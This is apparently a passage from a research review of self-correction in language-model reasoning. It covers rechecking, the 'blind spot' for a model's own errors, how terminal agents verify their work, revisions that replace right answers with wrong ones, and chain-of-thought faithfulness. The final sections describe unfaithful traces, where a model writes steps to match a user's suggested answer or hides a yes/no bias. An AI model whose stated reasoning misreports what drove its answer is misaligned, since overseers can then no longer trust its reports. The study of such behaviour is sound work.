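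The corrective share also depends on how researchers collect the rechecks. For another part of their study, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, and about 30% were corrective.

They then tested the effect of suppressing rechecks. Whenever a model began one, a program inserted a statement that no further checking was needed. Traces became 11% to 13% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A selective version compared each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in the collection and suppressed it only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. This shortened traces by about 8% to 9% and changed average accuracy by less than one point in either direction. The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 20.3% for the selective version, but that figure is from the version that suppresses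 every recheck. The selective version's largest reduction was 16.8%.

### Visible contradictions and mere suspicion

Kim and colleagues distinguish two triggers for self-correction. A correction is reactive when the model responds to a visible sign of error in the trace, such as a contradiction or a failed check. It is proactive when the model rechecks an earlier step without any such sign. In the 17 × 24 example, the model simply wrote "Wait" and rechecked its work, so the correction was proactive. It would have been reactive if the model had tested 398 by dividing it by 17 and got a remainder.

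GPT-5 searched the traces for cases in which a model started down a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In six ordinary language models, it found 10 to 44 such traces per model, out of 4,800. In four reasoning models, it found 622 to 755 per model, which is 13% to 16% if each of these models also had 4,800 traces.

| Reasoning model | Corrections after a visible error | Corrections after suspicion alone | Suspicions that were justified |
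|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 22.2% | 15.8% |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | 65.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 69.3% | 30.7% | 23.9% |

Visible errors therefore set off most successful corrections, even in reasoning models. The last column gives the share of suspicion-triggered "corrections" that occurred when the reasoning really was wrong, which averages 24.4%. The other three quarters fail the first of the four conditions. The column must cover more than successful corrections, because those all start from a wrong path by definition.

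The share of suspicions that are justified should be compared with the share of randomly chosen points in the same traces where the reasoning is wrong. An accurate model's reasoning is seldom wrong, so if its suspicions arose at random, few would be justified. A low share can therefore still be better than chance, and isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgment.

An experiment with failed traces gives better evidence that doubt is useful. Kim and colleagues took wrong solutions from two ordinary Qwen3 models, cut them at four points between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the model continue. In some continuations they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With these phrases, around 15% of the failed solutions reached the right answer, even though the phrases don't identify the mistake. Without a phrase, almost none of the solutions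 cut at 90% recovered. The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the same phrase would make a right one wrong.

Expressing doubt matters more than the particular word used. Blocking nine words of doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered accuracy by around 10% in two distilled models, which sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead. Training the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on 800 correct traces written without doubt had a larger effect, lowering its AIME 2024 score from 80.0% to 43.3%. The traces may also have taught it to reason less in general, so the whole loss can't be attributed to missing doubt.

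Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that occasional doubt is enough. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and let η be the level it has to reach. If a word of doubt comes next with a probability of at least ρ, and each one reduces the uncertainty by at least δ, then the expected number of tokens τ needed satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\le\frac{H_0-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

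The argument assumes that each expression of doubt helps, which is the point in dispute. Low entropy also means only that the model is certain, so a model that is certain of 398 has reached the target too.

### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may have that ability but not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer comes at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently has the necessary knowledge.

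The test has three sets of errors. One consists of 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake. The third has 448 solutions with real mistakes by language models, though not by the models under test. Tsui ran 14 open-weight models without reasoning and counted how often each reached the right final answer:

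| Condition | Trivial questions | Altered GSM8K solutions | Real mistakes by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

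The "blind spot" is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the error moves from the user's message to its own reply:

$$B=1-\frac{A_{\text{reply}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

The blind spot is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%, for the average accuracies on the altered GSM8K solutions. Averaged over all models and sets, it was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. The models could therefore fix most of these errors but usually didn't start correcting them.

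Models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, when the error was in the model's own reply, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer in 97.6% of cases, while Qwen3-14B with thinking off did so in 0.4% (one question out of 286). The blind spot also appeared in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Truncation doesn't explain the blind spot, since raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 on the hardest set barely changed the results for errors in the model's reply.

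It is less clear what the test shows about a model's "own" errors, because the models hadn't written these errors. The two versions also set different tasks, since a user who states an answer seems to invite comment on it, whereas a reply that reads "The answer is 3." is already complete and the most likely continuation is to end it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who a text is attributed to from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The scoring adds another difference, because a model replying to a user can get credit by solving the problem from scratch without finding the mistake.

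### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui also took errors that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in their own output, and moved them to the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught but didn't. The model might lack the knowledge to correct the remaining errors, or it might have the knowledge but fail to use it whether the error is in its own output or the user's message.

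Even the lower bound is uncertain, because one of the results, 5.3%, has a margin of 5.1 points and is based on 76 errors. A model that tries a problem again may also get it right by chance, without catching the error.

The 64.5% and the 4.3–10.8% measure different things. When the error was in the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer for 65.2% of the altered GSM8K solutions, but for only 4.3–10.8% of its own natural errors, depending on the source. Planted errors are usually in problems the model can solve, while natural errors tend to occur where it is weak. Tsui therefore points out that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

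### Proposed causes

Tsui's main explanation is that developers train ordinary models on polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five data sets of such answers, the median example had none of the words Tsui counted as correction markers. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the median example had 30 in one set and 170 in the other. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because reasoning traces are much longer and the list includes common words such as "but" and "no".

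Training provides a better test. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of which weren't about mathematics, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the altered GSM8K solutions, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own reply. But accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message, and that drop also makes the blind spot smaller.

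This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B didn't get better at fixing wrong answers when its training traces contained more repairs, but both results can be right. Every version of the training data in that experiment consisted of reasoning traces, which may be enough to teach a model to recheck its work. Finding a natural error also takes skill that the model may lack and that more examples of repairs don't necessarily provide.

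A second explanation concerns the model's activations. Tsui recorded them at the last token of the error in both versions and averaged the difference over N examples:

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{reply}}-h_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply should make the text look more like a user's message. Subtracting three times d raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the altered GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%.

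So, at least in these two small models, how the model represents a text's role affects whether it corrects errors in that text. At a higher setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker for a new reply before correcting the error, as if it were answering a user. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it hardly moved the activations along d. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose that the blind spot arises when errors grow as they pass through the network. But in their proof of when "Wait" should help, they derive one inequality and then state its opposite.

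### Reasoning models on the same test

Reasoning models showed a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The clearest comparison is between Qwen3's two modes. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time when the error was in its own reply, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning thinking on raised it to 89.4%. Both modes use the same parameters, so the model didn't lack the ability to correct these errors with thinking off.

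An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was an exception, with a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. A small blind spot also doesn't mean that a model corrects most errors. On the real mistakes by other models, this distilled model was right 49.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 48.9% when it was in the model's reply, so its blind spot was close to zero even though it got more than half of the problems wrong either way.

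### Detecting an error and repairing it

A final answer that stays wrong doesn't show whether the model missed the error or found it and couldn't fix it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately for ten terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer and reading the output. The agents decide what to test, but they get feedback from the computer, so their repairs aren't purely self-correction within a trace.

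Language models acting as judges located the point at which an agent first had a complete solution. The team then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the official test for the task. This told them whether the solution was correct before the agent began to check it. The averages over the ten agents were:

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Does the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% |
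| If the solution is wrong, does the check detect it? | 61.43% |
| If the check reports an error, is the solution really wrong? | 92.65% |
| If the check finds no error, is the solution correct? | 51.52% |
| If the agent detects a real error, does it repair it? | 49.36% |

The agents almost always checked their solutions, but they missed nearly four in ten wrong ones and repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Multiplying the two averages suggests that they detected and repaired about 30% of wrong solutions. Repair rates also varied more between agents (24% to 76%) than detection rates did (49% to 72%).

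The checks passed about 90% of correct solutions, but only slightly more than half of the solutions that passed were correct, because so many first solutions were wrong. The formula for the value of a confirmation, applied to these averages, implies that only about 31% of first solutions were right. If 80% had been right and the checks had worked equally well, about 90% of the solutions that passed would have been correct.

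Agents with higher repair rates also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. This doesn't show that better repair raised accuracy, because a more capable agent will probably do better at both. Luo and colleagues also tried to train repair directly. A smaller model wrote a first solution, a stronger model took over to check and repair it, and the smaller model learned from that continuation. Its success rate rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points in three versions of the experiment. The gain was 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than when the stronger model had done the whole task, which suggests that models learn correction better from mistakes like their own.

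## When revising helps and when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one

A model that revises its answer can correct a mistake, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In most studies that compare them, traces with revisions end in a wrong answer more often than traces without. Hard problems give a model more reason to revise and also produce more wrong answers, so this difference alone doesn't show that revising lowers accuracy.

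### Why the simple comparison misleads

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems, with these invented results:

| Problems | Traces without a revision | Traces with a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 of 900 right (90%) | 92 of 100 right (92%) |
| Hard | 40 of 200 right (20%) | 200 of 800 right (25%) |
| All | 850 of 1,100 right (77%) | 292 of 900 right (32%) |

Traces that contain a revision are more accurate than traces without one on both easy and hard problems. Overall, though, they are 45 percentage points less accurate, because most of them come from hard problems.

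A standard formula separates the two influences. Let S be 1 if a trace contains a revision and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the trace ends correctly when the model revises, and $Y_0$ be 1 if it would have ended correctly without revising. The observed difference in accuracy is then

$$\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid S=1]}_{\text{effect of revising}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid S=1]-E[Y_0\mid S=0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

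If revisions are random within each difficulty level of the invented example, revising adds 4.7 points and the second part is −49.5 points.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the influence of difficulty, but it does not fully remove the influence of earlier errors, because a model tends to revise the attempts that have gone wrong. Most of the successful corrections that Kim and colleagues found followed a visible error. To isolate the effect of revising, researchers have to change how much the model revises, or compare a trace's answers before and after a revision.

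### Shifts in strategy

The largest comparison comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. They tested versions of each model saved at regular intervals during training. The smallest model attempted MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. The two larger models attempted only the mathematics problems. Eight attempts per problem at each of four temperatures produced just over a million traces.

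A program first looked for cues such as "wait" or "actually" to find possible shifts. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had changed its strategy, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority of human raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The method misses any change of strategy that comes without such a cue.

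A shift appeared in 6.31% of the traces. For the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were right, compared with 16.44% of those without. Most of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. About 83% of the traces with a shift were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. If the traces without a shift had been spread over the three tasks in the same proportions, about 5.2% of them would have been right, and the gap would have been 2.6 percentage points instead of 13.9.

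On mathematics alone, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without one. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the difference fell from 18.4 points to 8.3, so problem difficulty explains more than half of it.

The remaining 8.3 points don't measure harm either, because the prompts instructed the models to reconsider whenever a check failed. The crossword prompt included the wording to use, starting with "Wait, we need to reconsider". A shift in this study therefore often marks an attempt in which a check had already failed.

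The crossword results are unusable because one table shows traces with a shift scoring 10.5 points higher, while another, covering the same number of traces, shows them scoring 6.2 points lower. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 also conflict, with shifts in 4.96% of its traces in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

### A strict test for an "aha" moment

DeepSeek's paper on R1 had drawn attention to "aha" moments, in which a model seems to realise mid-trace that it should try something else. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro turned this into a test with three conditions. For a given problem, let $P_k(\text{right})$ be the share of attempts at checkpoint k that are right, and $P_k(\text{shift})$ the share that contain a shift. Checkpoint k counts as an "aha" moment if:

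1. the model nearly always failed the problem before, so $P_i(\text{right})<\delta_1$ at every earlier checkpoint i
2. it rarely shifted on that problem before, so $P_i(\text{shift})<\delta_2$ at every earlier checkpoint
3. attempts with a shift now do better than attempts overall, so $P_k(\text{right}\mid\text{shift})-P_k(\text{right})>\delta_3$

Such moments were rare. The researchers report a rate of 1.79% across all tasks and temperatures, and about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.7.

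But the test makes them rare almost by design. The first condition excludes problems the model could already solve fairly often, which are the ones where it is most able to correct a slip. The third condition usually depends on a single attempt, because shifts occur in only about 2.6% of mathematics traces, and a set of eight attempts has only a 19% chance of containing even one. The result counts against the idea that these models often have a sudden insight into problems they could never solve before, but it provides little evidence about ordinary corrections, such as changing 17 × 4 = 58 to 68.

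### When revisions come, and what they look like

The timing of revisions might be more informative than whether they occur. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 100 Qwen3-8B traces for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The same model, with thinking off, then scored every line for how strongly it went back on earlier work. A cluster is a group of at least two such backtracks, each within 500 words of the next. The table uses scores of 50 and above, which are fairly substantial backtracks:

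| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a substantial backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | about 98% |
| Median position of the first one, in words | 2,500 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| Median length of trace, in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Clusters per trace | 1.21 | 3.99 | 1.42 | 3.36 |

The first substantial backtrack comes earlier in correct traces, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success. But correct traces are also much shorter, and relative to length, their first backtrack comes later. Dividing its median position by the median trace length puts it about 43% of the way through a correct 2024 trace and 23% of the way through a wrong one. An early backtrack may mean that the model caught its error in time, or just that the problem was easier and the model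 had something to check sooner.

Length also accounts for most of the difference in clusters. In the 2024 set, wrong traces have about three times as many clusters as correct ones, but the rates per 1,000 words are roughly 0.27 and 0.21. In the 2025 set, the rates are almost equal.

Correct and wrong traces differ more clearly near the end. In the last twentieth of the 2024 traces, 4% to 5% of lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones, using a lower threshold for counting a line as a backtrack. But a model that has found a convincing answer has little left to revise, so the lower rate of backtracking may result from success rather than cause it. The comparison also pools traces from different problems, although 100 attempts per problem would have allowed a comparison within each one.

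A single strong backtrack is a poor sign of failure. In the 2024 set, only 55% of the lines that scored between 60 and 70 came from wrong traces. Clusters of backtracks aren't clearly a better warning sign than length. Dropping every trace longer than 10,000 words left a set that was 82.9% accurate, while filtering by clusters left one that was 77.8% accurate. The cluster filter did do better than a limit of 8,000 words.

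Lee and colleagues tested whether signs of unproductive doubt still distinguish wrong traces from right ones of similar length. They defined six signs:

- repeated passages
- hedging, such as "not sure" or "hold on"
- abandoned approaches
- contradictions, such as "this is impossible"
- numbers that the model computes again and again
- a trace much longer than others for the same problem

They then sorted 960 AIME 2024 traces from a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model into five groups by length and compared the rates of four of these signs. Only recomputation clearly separated wrong traces from right ones. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recomputations per 100 words and right ones had 4.9, and the difference persisted in every group except the longest. Hedging occurred about 0.5 times per 100 words in both wrong and right traces. Abandoned approaches and contradictions were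 too rare at this scale to support strong conclusions.

The paper's abstract claims more than this, naming hedging, abandonment and contradiction as behaviours that length doesn't explain. Wrong traces had over four times as many abandoned approaches per trace, but they were also longer. Traces of equal length can also come from problems of very different difficulty, so even the recomputation result doesn't show that recomputing causes errors.

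### Right answers that the model gave up

Some traces directly show a model replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight 32-billion-parameter models with budgets from 500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, a program added "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget ran out, the program closed the trace. A "negative flip" is a change from a right answer at one budget to a wrong answer at the next.

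The team read 80 randomly chosen negative flips on AIME problems, all from a model distilled from R1. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16 (20%), it switched to a different method, which could be valid, and made a mistake in carrying it out. In the other 10 (12.5%), the text became repetitive and unfocused, and the answer changed without a clear reason.

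In the paper's example of an explicit rejection, the model has correctly counted 220 possibilities by 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it has rechecked its count, decided that it may have overcounted, and changed its answer to 198. This looks just like self-correction to a reader who doesn't know the correct answer.

These cases show how harmful revisions happen, but the paper's data on how often they happen aren't reliable. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, negative flips (from right to wrong) outnumber positive ones (from wrong to right). From 12,000 tokens on, they count 79 negative flips and 24 positive ones. On 60 problems, a net loss of 55 correct answers would have reduced accuracy from 55.8% to below zero, but the measured accuracy at 16,000 tokens was 54.9%, a drop of about half a problem.

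Some of these models had also tried to stop with the right answer, and might never have revised it if the program hadn't inserted "Wait". The team therefore looked at 312 traces that the model had extended beyond 8,000 tokens by itself, and found that accuracy was lower in the longer ones. But most of these traces came from harder problems, so this comparison is confounded by difficulty, which the forced budgets had avoided.

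Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, searched for abandoned right answers without extending the trace. They split each trace into lines, forced an answer before the first line and after every line, and found the first and last points at which the forced answer was right. They counted a trace as harmful if the forced answer was right at any point but the final answer was wrong. The error that led to the wrong answer should then come after the last point at which the forced answer was right.

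Most of their tests used models that take images as well as text. A judge model sorted the errors made after the last correct point in 4,842 harmful traces from these tests into misread images, miscalculations and faulty logic. Miscalculation was not the most common type for any combination of model and test. In one trace about a food web, the model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

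The text-only models Qwen3 and InternS1 had harmful rates of 22.1% and 20.3% on GPQA, and both had a rate of 33.3% on AIME 2025. The AIME rate may represent only four problems for Qwen3 and six for InternS1, because all of Qwen3's AIME scores are multiples of one twelfth and all of InternS1's are multiples of one eighteenth.

The rates also include answers that were only guesses or placeholders. Five independent random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time, and the Qwen3 traces on GPQA averaged about 125 lines. Forced answers from the same trace are far from independent, but Mo and colleagues found that early ones are often placeholders. If the last correct answer was a lucky guess, the text after it may contain no new error.

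Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as an explanation because the harmful rate was about 24% on questions without options, compared with 11% on multiple-choice questions. The argument is reasonable, since lucky guesses should be rarer without options. It isn't decisive, because only traces with a wrong final answer can count as harmful, and wrong final answers may be more common on questions without options.

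### Changing how much a model revises

The harmful rate also leaves out traces in which later text repaired an answer. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped each trace as soon as five forced answers in a row agreed, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rule apparently stopped some models at a wrong answer that they would have corrected. Letting these models continue was better on average, even though they sometimes lost a right answer by doing so.

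Accuracy also fell when Long and colleagues suppressed all rechecks and when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first written answer. These results contradict the simple reading of the correlations, at least for the amount of revising these models do on their own.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro went in the opposite direction and prompted the model to reconsider. After a first attempt at each question, they queried the smallest model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.4 points. The paper's introduction presents this as a gain under high uncertainty, but the figure covers all the problems. The researchers report that the gain was larger for the fifth of the attempts in which the model was least certain, measured by the average entropy of its token probabilities.

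The gain might not carry over to a better model. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong. Given the accuracy of the first attempts, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. With the same two rates and 80% of first answers right, the cue would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points. A stronger model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it would also have fewer wrong answers to correct.

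On crosswords, the cue raised the score by only 0.45 points. The model changed about 62% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 7% of its wrong answers. The score didn't fall because nine in ten of the model's first answers were wrong, so it had many more answers to correct than to lose.

The same arithmetic may explain why the best token budget depended on difficulty in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and at about 7,500 on the hardest. Once a model has solved nearly all the easy problems, forcing it to continue puts many right answers at risk and can correct only a few wrong ones.

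The model's own shifts aren't reliably useful, even when it is uncertain. For the smallest model on mathematics, traces with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate than traces without one when the model was fairly certain, and 7.4 points less accurate when it was uncertain. After d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accounted for the problem and other factors, the difference among the uncertain traces was too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear whether those shifts helped, did harm or made no difference.

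Training might reduce harmful revision and keep the useful kind. When Lee and colleagues trained a model segment by segment, it abandoned 41% fewer approaches and pointed out contradictions 13% more often than under the method they had built on, with traces of almost the same length. Average accuracy rose slightly, but the training changed too many things at once to attribute that gain to fewer abandoned approaches.

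### Backtracking without a written trace

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found that backtracking goes with higher accuracy in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations repeatedly through the same layers instead of writing text. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could read off the answer it would give after each one. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, in 25 different orders, and let it run for 30 passes.

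The model backtracked in 32% of cases, meaning that one option led for at least three passes in a row, another then led for at least three, and the model ended on the second. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

The model ended on the right answer in 52% of cases with a backtrack. Cui and Ye report that these cases were "34%" more accurate than those without one, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A difference of 34 points would put the cases without a backtrack at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a relative increase from about 39% is more plausible.

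This comparison has the same weakness as the ones for written traces, because the researchers didn't control whether the model backtracked. The questions on which it switched may have been ones where it knew enough to reject a tempting wrong option. Unlike in written traces, backtracking couldn't coincide with longer reasoning, because every question got the same 30 passes.

Comparing the model's answers before and after each backtrack gives better evidence. In Cui and Ye's breakdown, the model always abandoned a wrong option, and in 72% of backtracks it was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. If the breakdown covers every backtrack, stopping the model just before the switch would have given a wrong answer each time, whereas letting it continue gave the right answer about half the time. But it would be surprising if the model had never abandoned a right answer, and the breakdown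 may leave those cases out.

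## Unmentioned corrections, and answers that contradict the trace

When a model writes out a correction, the reader can see that it revised its reasoning. But a model can also correct an error without mentioning it, giving a right answer after a trace that was heading for a wrong one. Sometimes the trace reaches the right answer and the response gives a wrong one. Either case makes the trace look unreliable, but a trace can be reliable in several ways, and researchers use the word "faithful" for all of them.

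### Three senses of a reliable trace

The steps of a trace can be judged by whether they are valid, whether they caused the answer, and whether they report what the model relied on. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the first criterion and calls reasoning faithful if it gives a reasonable argument for the conclusion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) uses the second and tests whether changing a step changes the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) uses the third and requires the written steps to correspond to the reasoning the model used.

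Invented versions of the 17 × 24 trace show how these properties come apart:

| What happens | Valid steps? | Caused the answer? | Reports what the model relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace calculates 340 + 68 = 408, but the model knew 408 by heart and would have given it anyway | Yes | No | No |
| The trace calculates 340 + 58 = 398, and the response copies 398 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user has suggested 408, so the model writes 350 + 58 = 408 to match, and the response copies it | No | Yes | No |
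| The trace says "I remember that this is 408", which is true, and the model would have answered 408 without writing it | No argument to check | No | Yes |

The property that matters depends on the reader. A student who wants to check the sum needs valid steps, even if the model had memorized the result. A developer looking for the source of a wrong answer can use the trace that ends in 398, because the slip in it caused the mistake. Someone who wants to know whether the user's suggestion influenced the answer needs a trace that reports any such influence.

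Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unreported influences by asking models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one version and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04%.

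In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always denied that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that the two are in different hemispheres. Asked the reverse, it again answered "no" in 63% of attempts, in one case arguing that the comparison isn't meaningful for places so far apart. Each argument looks plausible alone, and the model doesn't mention a leaning towards "no" in either. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls.

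### Open and silent recovery

The distinction between open and silent recovery from errors goes back to Yee and colleagues. They took correct solutions to school word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a reasoning model in the current sense. In each solution they changed one number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it, and let the same model continue. People then read every continuation that reached the right answer and sorted it by how the model had recovered.

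A recovery counted as unfaithful if nothing readable in the text supported the right value, as in "17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 408". It counted as faithful if the model pointed out the error. It also counted as faithful if the model simply wrote the right value or redid the calculation, without saying that anything had been wrong. The unfaithful category is therefore narrower than "unmentioned", and some of the recoveries that this table counts as supported were silent too. The figures are for GSM8K, with changes of up to 3 in either direction:

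| Model | Recovered, with support in the text | Recovered, without support | Didn't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.8% | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.2% | 66.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1% | 41.1% | 57.8% |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 almost never showed how they had recovered. All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. Increasing the error from 1 to 101 raised GPT-4's supported recoveries on GSM8K from 50.7% to 81.1% and lowered its unsupported ones from 28.4% to 16.7%. For Claude 3 Opus, nearly all of the gain was in unsupported recoveries, which rose from 65.0% to 87.9%.

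Yee and colleagues conclude that models have two distinct modes of reasoning, because the same change in conditions affects the two kinds of recovery differently. That is more than the data require. Suppose that a model recovers with probability r, and that a recovery shows in the text with probability a. Then

$$\text{supported}=r\,a,\qquad \text{unsupported}=r\,(1-a)$$

On one of the other problem sets, repeating the wrong number before GPT-4 took over lowered supported recoveries from 51.3% to 16.3% and raised unsupported ones from 23.0% to 36.5%. In the formula, the overall recovery rate r falls from 74% to 53%, and the supported share of recoveries a falls from 69% to 31%. A single way of recovering would produce this pattern if the repetition also made the model less likely to write down its correction. The experiment shows that recovering and showing the recovery can vary separately,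 but not whether supported and unsupported recoveries come from different kinds of reasoning.

### Inserted errors and task difficulty

Jia and Mu applied a similar method to harder questions. They took solutions that had reached the right answer in at least three steps and altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, and others inserted a false claim, such as that the correct option was impossible.

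The continuation could end in three ways. In a silent bypass, the model ignores the altered step and continues with the original, correct reasoning. In an open correction, it flags the problem and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracy column in the table gives the model's score before any alteration.

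| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Silent bypass | Open correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
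| R1-distilled, 7 billion | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Within each of the three models, errors propagate more where the model's own accuracy is lower. The distilled model fits this pattern because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and errors propagated less on MMLU, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception.

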